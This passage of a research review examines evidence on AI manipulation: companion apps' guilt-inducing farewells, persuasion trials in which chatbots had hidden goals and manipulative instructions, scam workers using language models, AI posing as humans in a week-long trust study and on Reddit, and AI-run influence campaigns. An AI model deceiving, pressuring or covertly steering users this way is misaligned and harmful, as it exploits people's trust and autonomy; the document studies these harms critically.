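Chen and Hiniker call such practices "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns", meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's urge to look after a relationship. The interviews show how several tactics can build on one another over months, which a 15-minute experiment can't. But with 16 participants, recruited largely through online communities, they can't show how common the tactics are. Some participants also valued what they received, including one who felt less lonely while travelling because her companion talked as if it knew the place.

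### Learned, written or designed?

The transcripts alone can't establish that companion apps have learned to pressure users to stay because this earns money, since the same clingy reply to a goodbye can have several causes.

| Cause | How it could produce a clinging farewell | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | Training rewarded replies that kept people talking | Compare the model before and after that training, using the same instructions |
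| Written instructions | The company or a character's author described the companion as needy or jealous | Read the instructions, then remove them and see whether the farewell changes |
| Product design | Staff wrote a notification or an account deletion screen | Inspect the app and check whether users with different companions see the same message |

The clinging may also be incidental, picked up from fiction in the model's training text.

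De Freitas and colleagues infer from the contrast with Flourish that an app's purpose affects how it behaves. That is plausible, but they tested Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie by picking popular characters at random, and some of those characters may have been possessive because their creators wrote them that way. The suicide threat in Chen and Hiniker's study was probably partly due to the character's description too. The company is still responsible, because it chose to offer the character and could have blocked the threat.

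Messages on fixed screens are easier to attribute. Neuroscience News reports that some apps try to make people feel guilty when they delete their accounts. An app can do this without any learning. Someone designed the app to send the woman notifications while she was away visiting her boyfriend, but a language model probably wrote the jealous wording.

The remedy depends on the cause. If the behaviour comes from a deletion screen's wording or a character description that includes jealousy, the company can quickly rewrite the text. If it comes from training, new instructions may only reduce it, and the company may have to change the training reward. The audit shows that companion apps produce manipulative farewells, and the simulations show that training on engagement could produce them, but no published study has yet traced an app's farewells back to such training.

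### Are users attached or addicted?

People who talk to a companion chatbot every day may speak of love or addiction, and researchers often borrow these words. Psychologists use them more narrowly. Dolan (2026) explains in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that an attachment bond serves four functions. A person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort, draws confidence from them to explore the world, and feels distress when separated. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite harm.

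Dolan reports on a 2026 review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues, who checked 12 studies of social robots and chatbots against these definitions. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with such systems, but that the studies do not establish true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review does not claim to be exhaustive, and the team had lost the records of its original search. Still, the weakness it identifies in the research is real, because people who like a chatbot and use it often can appear attached to it if a questionnaire is loosely worded.

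De Freitas, by contrast, argues that users of AI companions show evidence of all four markers, according to Harvard D3. He draws partly on a study of 14 Replika users. Interviews with so few people can show that someone describes each marker, but not that most users show all four or that the markers last.

The strongest evidence on his side is users' grief when a companion changes. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with grief and anger, which *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares to withdrawal, "even if not clinically diagnosable". Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports similar grief after updates to companions' personalities. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches damaged trust and left people mourning the relationship. But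 distress at separation is only one of the four functions, and people also grieve for things they are not attached to in this sense, such as a cancelled television series.

Some people describe losing control of their chatbot use. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by users who wrote about their own addictive use of chatbots. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) says that this use affected their daily lives and that chatbot design could be partly to blame. Because the researchers chose entries that described addiction, the sample can't show how many users have the problem. It also can't show whether the chatbot caused it or whether people who were already struggling used the chatbot more.

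A better study would follow new users for several months, assign some of them at random to a companion that lets them leave without protest, and measure users' control over their use as well as their affection for the companion. The result wouldn't determine whether a farewell is manipulative, since a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say kept people talking when they had chatted with it for only 15 minutes.

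## How far do AI conversations change beliefs and actions, and does a profile help?

To measure whether a chatbot changes what people think or do, and not just how long they keep talking, researchers give it a goal, such as winning support for a policy. They randomly assign people to talk to it or do something else, and compare the groups' opinions and choices. A single conversation often has a sizeable effect. Giving the chatbot a profile of the person has added much less, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion in everyday use had almost no effect.

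### DeepMind's nine experiments

For the 2026 Google DeepMind study that separates propensity from efficacy, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with a total of 10,101 people. They tested three topics (public policy, finance and health), running one experiment on each topic in each of Britain, the United States and India. Depending on the topic, participants first gave an opinion on a policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

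About a third of them then read information cards that favoured one side. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model with a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In one version, its instructions also called for manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In the other, it had only the hidden goal, and its instructions forbade deception and invented facts.

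Finally, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also give up part of their bonus to donate, invest or try a supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the charities, funds and supplements did not exist.

The study reports its results as odds ratios. Among people who had put most of their imaginary money in the fund the system was arguing against, 153 switched after reading the cards and 282 did not, so the odds of switching were 153/282, or 0.54. After talking to the model with manipulative instructions, 327 switched and 175 did not, for odds of 1.87. The odds ratio is 1.87/0.54, or about 3.4. The share who switched was 35% with the cards and 65% with the model, which is less than double, so an odds ratio of 3.4 does not mean that 3.4 times as many people switched.

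In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the model told to manipulate and the second is for the model with only a hidden goal. A figure of 1 means the conversation worked no better than the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Moved at least halfway to the extreme of their own side | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
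| Signed a petition or asked for an adviser | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Gave up bonus money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Actions mostly changed less than opinions did. About 40% of people signed the petition after talking to the model told to manipulate, compared with 34% after reading the cards. The 95% confidence intervals include 1 for both donation figures in public policy, both adviser figures in finance and all but two of the health figures, so those differences could be due to chance.

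The weak results in health may be due more to the cards than to the model. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and 46% of the people who could switch sides did so after reading them, compared with 35% in finance and 31% in public policy. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country or on one topic is a poor guide to results in another.

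### Did the manipulative tactics work?

In the public policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained at least one manipulative tactic when its instructions called for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. But about 49% of people switched sides in the first case and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People were less likely to change their opinion in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. No tactic was significantly associated with what people did. These are only correlations, so appeals to fear may put people off, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

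The counts are approximate because another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with ordinary human raters on only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult cases.

The experiments show that a model with a hidden goal can change opinions and some choices, but not that manipulation caused the change, since the same conversations contained ordinary arguments and information. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their measure "persuasive efficacy". Google has used the method in its published assessment of Gemini 3 Pro.

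### Hidden goals in shopping and personal advice

An earlier trial made the harm to the user more explicit. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful trackers included one that might not exist and one with a low price but a costly subscription. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

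All three assistants ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one tried to help. The manipulative one was told to steer the user towards a particular harmful option, and that it would earn 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics.

In the emotional problems, people moved to a harmful option in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 12.8% with the neutral one. In the financial problems, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The neutral assistant's figure for these problems is 35.8% in the paper's abstract but 28.3% in its results, so the gap was somewhere between 24 and 33 percentage points.

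Part of that gap comes from the neutral assistant's good advice, which people with the manipulative assistants didn't get. The neutral assistant moved people to the best financial option in about 32% of cases, compared with about 5% for the manipulative ones. The participants also had only a short description of the unnamed products and nobody else to ask. Real shoppers can read reviews, and they lose money if they choose badly.

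As in DeepMind's experiments, extra tactics added little, but they did make the manipulation easier to detect. In the financial problems, 28.9% of people who talked to the assistant with the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal. Even so, more than three quarters of participants in each manipulative group found their assistant helpful.

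Disclosure does not always protect people either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot promoted sponsored products. When participants were warned of this in advance and saw the products labelled as sponsored, 55.5% still chose one, compared with about 61% without the warning, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%. A seller may therefore lose more sales by hiding the chatbot's intent than by disclosing the sponsorship. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, the labelled version would not count as manipulation, although it sold more than the version that hid its intent.

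### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

A far larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), compared the possible sources of a chatbot's influence. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

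Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. But two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by about 3 points. This suggests that how a company finishes training a model can matter more than its size.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to build a reward model that predicted how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This increased opinion change by an average of 2.3 points for two open models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The most advanced models gained only about 0.6 points. Training the open models only to imitate 9,000 persuasive conversations made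 no clear difference.

The method resembles the loop behind a feed because the system bases each reply on the conversation so far. A small model that runs on a laptop can use it, so this kind of influence doesn't require one of the largest models.

The most effective instruction, to supply facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Appeals to the person's moral values were less effective than the plain instruction. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

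The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, though the persuasion looks rational. A person can't check 25 claims in nine minutes, so they may believe they are weighing evidence when some of it is false.

The volume of information also helps explain why chatbots beat people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several groups, including 56 elite debaters who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points and the AI by 4.6 points more. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The debaters had to type, so the result may not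 carry over to conversations in person.

### From opinions to actions

People's opinions can change without their actions changing, and vice versa. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports on 14,779 British adults who could sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Signing required a name, an email address and consent to further emails. In two experiments, talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

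Instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to win support for a petition, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. It still raised the signing rate by 16.2 points. Across conditions, the researchers found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing, but with only 15 conditions in one experiment and 8 in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

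One strategy, commitment escalation, resembles the foot-in-the-door technique. It raised signing by 20.6 points, close to the average for all eight strategies, so building up commitments was not especially effective here. The most effective strategy, which could combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

The chatbot mostly got signatures from people who already supported the cause, and changed the opinions of people who didn't. A high signing rate may therefore mean that it prompted supporters to act, which is useful to a campaign but different from winning over opponents.

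### What does a profile add?

An advertiser with a profile of someone can choose a message for that person, and a language model can write it at almost no cost. Studies seem to disagree on whether this works, partly because they used different profile information and compared the tailored message with different alternatives.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and someone reserved and quiet. In the first two experiments, 120 and 471 participants compared the advertisements in each pair. Extraverts tended to prefer the advertisement written for extraverts, and the pattern was similar for openness and conscientiousness. Agreeableness made no detectable difference.

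Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people each debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 in a short online exchange. Some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher than in debates between people who lacked it.

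The 81.2% increase in the odds combines the effect of the profile with the difference between GPT-4 and a human opponent. Without the profile, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher than a person's, though this could be chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the profile itself raised the odds by about 49%. This difference was reported as significant in the original paper (*p* = 0.04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, traced that result to a calculation error and changed the value to 0.07. The corrected interval runs from a 3% decrease in the odds to a 128% increase, so the benefit could be anywhere from none to large.

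The political experiments with 76,977 people gave much more precise estimates. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it. They also used details such as age, gender and party to train other versions. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point.

| Study | What the system used | Compared with | Difference |
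|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, first two experiments | One personality trait | An advertisement for the opposite trait | Clear preference for the matching advertisement on three of four traits |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without those facts | 49% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with demographic facts | A model without that information | 0.43 points |

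The comparison in the first row is likely to produce the largest difference. Suppose an extravert would rate an advertisement written for extraverts 62 out of 100, an ordinary one 60 and one written for introverts 50. The gap between the two tailored versions is 12 points, but an advertiser who switched from the ordinary version to the extraverts' version would gain only 2. The other 10 points arise because the introverts' version suits an extravert less well than the ordinary one, and nobody would have chosen to show it to them. These experiments also measured which advertisement people said was more effective, which is easier to change than what they buy or believe.

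Conversation narrows the gap further. An advertisement can't adjust to its reader without a profile, but people raise their objections to a chatbot within a turn or two, and it can answer them. Even the comparison group in a chatbot trial, where the chatbot has no profile, therefore gets a good deal of tailoring, so a profile can add only what the conversation doesn't reveal.

The kind of information used to tailor a message matters too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites an argument by Teeny and Matz that tailoring a message to a trait shouldn't help if the person gives that trait no weight. For example, a 40-year-old woman may not consider her age or gender when she thinks about housing policy. In an earlier trial by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring political messages to demographic facts did not make them more persuasive. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree that this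 result doesn't settle the matter and say it may be a lower bound, because they tried only one model and one way of instructing it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on advanced AI, puts the benefit of personalisation at between zero and about 3 percentage points. For a short political conversation, the lower half of that range seems more likely on present evidence. It's less clear that the same holds for a system that knows a user well. One method in the 2025 experiments learned from past conversations which replies worked on which kinds of people, and it also gained less than a percentage point. But it had no record of how the same person had responded over months, which a platform or a chatbot with memory can collect.

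A profile can reduce a chatbot's influence at first. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and for a third it had neither. After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the third group.

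The researchers suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the whole result, because the chatbot with memory had no stored information about users on the first day. It had only instructions to personalise its answers, and the awkward style these produced may be a cause. By the fifth day the gap had narrowed considerably. The rate at which people disclosed personal facts also rose faster with the chatbot that had memory, so a profile may help a system learn more about the user even when it doesn't make the advice more persuasive.

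### How long do the effects last?

Most of these trials measured opinions within minutes of the conversation. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The effects of repeated conversations could build up, but only to a limit if they keep fading at the same rate. Suppose someone has one such conversation every month, each adds 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated change survives until the next. The total would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it would level off just below 17. Real people might respond less each time because they have heard the arguments before, or more because they have come to trust the chatbot.

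Trust seems to grow with use. In the five-day study, Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, saw it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends. But everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so we can't tell how their answers would have changed without one. The topic also changed each day, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better than others.

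A month of daily conversation with a chatbot may change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Some received personal topics, some received impersonal ones, and others chose their own. The paper concludes that AI emotional support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. That would be the kind of preference shift researchers have simulated in recommender systems.

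Influence can also weaken with repetition. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed people short exercise videos in which software had put their own face on a fitter person's body. In a one-week trial with 28 people, the videos improved performance, but encouraging messages in a copy of the person's own voice did not. In a four-week trial with 31 people, those who watched the videos kept performing better than a control group, but their improvement slowed after two weeks. In interviews, participants said they got used to the videos but also adopted the fitter self as a goal. The timing is uncertain with so few people, and the videos encouraged exercise, which most people would welcome.

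### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of whether small covert influences add up. The researchers built a chatbot with features such as web search and voice, and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot argued against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

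Eight weeks of hidden arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, an effect barely distinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects would correspond to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The hidden arguments were rare. Only about 3.4% of conversations in that group mentioned basic income, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. But rarity doesn't fully explain the small estimate, because adjusting for the people who never received an argument raises it only to 0.068. The third of users with the most predicted openings also received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect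 grew over time.

A passing mention of a subject is probably too weak to change opinions. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in the hidden conversations and 212 in the open ones. When Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work, and last for a while, when people are discussing the subject.

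Although the chatbot rarely argued, users in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could change many minds by quietly adding one political instruction to a general-purpose chatbot. It doesn't settle whether stepwise influence works, because the chatbot didn't learn which arguments had moved a user, or begin with a modest claim and build on the user's agreement. It had the same instruction for eight weeks and could raise basic income at most once in a relevant conversation. A system trained to adapt in those ways would influence users more over the same number of conversations if people respond to a well-chosen sequence, but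 not if they lose interest in the subject.

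## How do fraudsters and covert campaigns use automated engagement?

Fraudsters follow their targets' reactions more closely than the chatbot in the eight-week trial, which never learned which arguments worked on a user. In romance-baiting, a scammer spends weeks or months becoming someone's friend or partner online, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. This is stepwise engagement because the scammer chooses each step based on the target's last response, and the manipulation is clearly intentional.

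### How romance-baiting works

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims of these scams and 145 people who had worked in them. Many of the workers were trafficking survivors whom criminal gangs had forced to send messages from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia.

The fraud begins with casual contact, such as a text that seems to have been sent to the wrong number. In the first few conversations, the worker learns the target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team uses this profile to decide whether to continue, and drops people who have little money, rarely reply or keep expressing doubts. If the target seems promising, the worker writes every day, shares an invented life story and gradually mentions some success with investments.

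Senior staff then take over. The victim puts a small sum into a fake trading platform, watches it appear to grow and can often withdraw some of it. The victim then invests larger sums, but when they try to withdraw this money, the scammers demand made-up fees or freeze the account. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The small first investment resembles the foot-in-the-door technique, but the early withdrawal probably matters more because it gives the victim some real evidence that the platform pays out. The scammers allow the withdrawal to mislead the victim. The selfish trustee in Dezfouli's investment game also began with generous repayments.

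### A week with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a language model could handle the trust-building stage. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online, and that each of them would chat with two people for a week. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI system posing as a person. The volunteers texted with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, and the conversations stayed platonic.

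In questionnaires at the end, participants reported more trust overall in the AI than in the human partner (*p* = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for perceived reliability or on a scale of online trust. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people) and the human partner with 18% (about four).

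The second result is weaker than the percentages make it look. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, so some participants may simply have preferred one app to the other. The numbers are also very small. An exact test gives *p* = 0.03 if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's, and *p* = 0.18 if none of them did.

The difference in trust is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, so they may have trusted it more because it gave them more attention. The cause would matter little to a fraudster, since constant attention is part of what the software offers.

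Ten of the 32 people who began the study withdrew, and most participants came from a university community. They had agreed to chat for a week, whereas a real target can stop replying on the first day. Installing an app is also a much smaller risk than investing one's savings, though real scammers have more than a week to build trust. The human partners lacked the experience of real scam workers, so the AI faced weaker competition than it would in a scam compound.

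When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Some participants had become suspicious during the week, but almost all of them accepted the AI's excuses.

### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested AI persuasion on people who, unlike Gressel's participants, did not know they were in a study. They posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. They used 13 accounts according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*, or "dozens" according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The researchers read each comment before posting it, so a person still controlled every step.

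The accounts posted more than a thousand comments, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The AI wrote some of them as if it were a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators said in their announcement that, for some replies, another model had first inferred the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts.

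The main result, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*, was that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than people's. In the controlled trial against elite debaters, AI moved opinions only about one and a half times as far as the debaters did. The two figures measure different things, and an ordinary forum comment is much easier to beat than a debater who has prepared for hours. The invented identities may also have helped, because readers who believed a post came from a survivor of sexual assault could give weight to an experience that was made up.

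The main objection was that users had agreed to argue with strangers, but had not consented to being profiled by researchers or to debating software that claimed a traumatic past. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but said the subject was important enough to justify it, according to an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum "without experimenting on non-consenting human subjects", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

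The researchers' concern about realism was reasonable, because people who know they are in a study may behave differently. But Velez and colleagues later tested hidden persuasion on voters they had recruited, so researchers can hide the persuasion without hiding the study. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, who argue for public-interest experiments on platforms in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, also called this experiment unethical.

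The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university also promised to investigate. Reddit issued formal legal demands against the researchers, who decided not to publish. Without a published paper, nobody outside the team can properly check the claim about persuasion.

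### The warning about swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about something far larger than the Zurich accounts, which one small team ran on one forum. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses in real time. The agents need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

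Older networks of fake accounts often post near-identical messages on a schedule, which helps platforms find them. An AI-run swarm could give each account its own style and habits. It could also test many versions of a message and spread the ones that get the most response. Social media feeds use the same kind of feedback to order real people's posts, but a swarm would use it to decide what its fake accounts say.

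Schroeder and colleagues worry most about false consensus. When thirty strangers independently reach the same conclusion, their agreement is some evidence for it. Readers may therefore be swayed by thirty agreeing accounts if they can't tell that one operator runs them all and that their agreement adds no evidence.

The paper presents these harms as conditional, and its main historical example supports that caution. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large covert campaign on Twitter. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or voter turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI could remove the cost and speed limits that held such campaigns back. That seems likely, but cheaper posts won't make a campaign more effective if few people see them.

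Schroeder and Badji (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that by October 2026 there was still no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They distinguish swarms from using AI to produce content and from centrally running a network of fake personas. The documented campaigns look much more like these two simpler practices.

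### Output, reach and influence

Most of the public evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what their customers ask for. The cases below come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Campaign | Output | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|
| A French advertising agency's fake newsrooms | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 websites, and more than 300 X accounts | Little engagement from real readers |
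| A Turkish company's platform aimed at Malaysian voters | About 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site | No evidence of spread to real communities |
| A Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister | Memes, videos and hashtags on several platforms | Usually no engagement, and at most 108 views for a meme on one site |
| Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network | Six posts from a single batch | From 57 views to more than 150,000 |
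| A pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts and news items for daily broadcasts | FM radio, Telegram channels and local news outlets |

The six Rybar posts come close to a natural experiment because one ChatGPT request produced them all. The account with the most-viewed post had more than 600,000 followers, while the account with the least-viewed had 827. OpenAI concludes that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI. The radio operation fits this pattern, since the station already had listeners. Anthropic found that material reached the most real people where state media distributed it.

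Both companies rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and is based largely on how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. In October 2026 OpenAI rated a Russian operation in Latin America 5, the highest rating for any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior. They also controlled a fake research centre, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. These employees seem to have produced much of the centre's published research themselves, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's highest-rated case therefore depended more on deceived people than on automated conversation.

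A high rating doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, and the threat reports don compare people who saw the material with similar people who didn't. DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question.

Operators' own figures are unreliable. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views or likes for one politician's account, but the platform existed partly to generate artificial ones. Staff also have a reason to exaggerate when they report to a superior.

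But the reports may miss the most effective campaigns. Companies often ban accounts before a campaign finds an audience, and they can't see models that run on someone else's computers. The ChatGPT user who described the Takaichi campaign belonged to a much larger Chinese effort that ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen locally. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, which apparently went ahead without its help.

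### What still needs people?

Scam workers now use language models for much of their writing and translation. From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI, and all said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers mostly copied messages into it to translate them, improve the tone or draft a reply. Some gangs were experimenting with automated greetings, or with having one worker answer several targets at once. None of the insiders described a scam in which AI handled the whole trust-building stage.

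A scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia used advertisements for a fake dating agency to lead young Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as a receptionist. The conversation then moved to Telegram, where the men received both automated messages and messages from human staff. A "mentor" pressed each man to complete a series of tasks, each costing more than the last. The scammers' own records suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify this.

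The most automated case in these reports is a group of fake dating apps that Anthropic uncovered. American users saw about three AI personas for every real person. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for these personas in two weeks, while paid gig workers handled video calls and followed users on social media to make the apps seem genuine. Users paid to keep messaging, so the operators made money without having to talk victims into a large investment.

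Romance-baiting gangs still give that last task to senior staff. A mistake then can waste weeks of work, and the person in charge has to handle a frightened or doubtful victim, the fake platform and the movement of money. Covert campaigns need people too. The Chinese effort employed at least hundreds of staff, and in the Central African Republic someone had to negotiate airtime with the national broadcaster.

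Government warnings describe similar mixes of software and human work. In 2025, the FBI issued a public alert about fake law firms that offer to recover money for scam victims. Its officials said the fraud targets vulnerable people, especially the elderly. OpenAI found accounts connected to this scheme, which used ChatGPT most often to translate private messages to and from the victims.

### Why cheap conversation matters

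The dating apps' 2.36 million messages come to about 169,000 a day. Writing that many by hand would take about 234 people, each writing one message a minute for twelve hours every day.

Suppose a scam takes an average of *L* from each person who pays, and talking to one target costs *c*. The conversation is worth starting if the chance of payment, *p*, satisfies

*pL* > *c*

With *L* = $5,000 and *c* = $100, the scammer needs more than one target in 50 to pay. If *c* falls to $1, the threshold drops to one in 5,000. Gangs now drop poor or sceptical people because their workers' time is limited. With cheap enough software, they could keep talking to those people for months, in case someone inherits money or becomes lonely after a divorce.

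Gressel's insiders said romance-baiting had not yet reached this point, because trafficked workers still cost less than access to commercial models. Cheaper AI could change that, as could police raids that make compounds more expensive to run. The gangs would then have more willing victims than their senior staff could handle, until software can manage the last stage too.

Cheap automated conversations help fraudsters more than political campaigns because fraudsters need so few successes. If 100,000 conversations each have a 0.1% chance of producing a $5,000 payment, they would bring in about $500,000 from 100 victims. The same success rate in a political campaign would change 100 votes, which would rarely decide a national election. The effect would also be very hard to detect in a persuasion trial, since only one person in a group of 1,000 would be persuaded on average.

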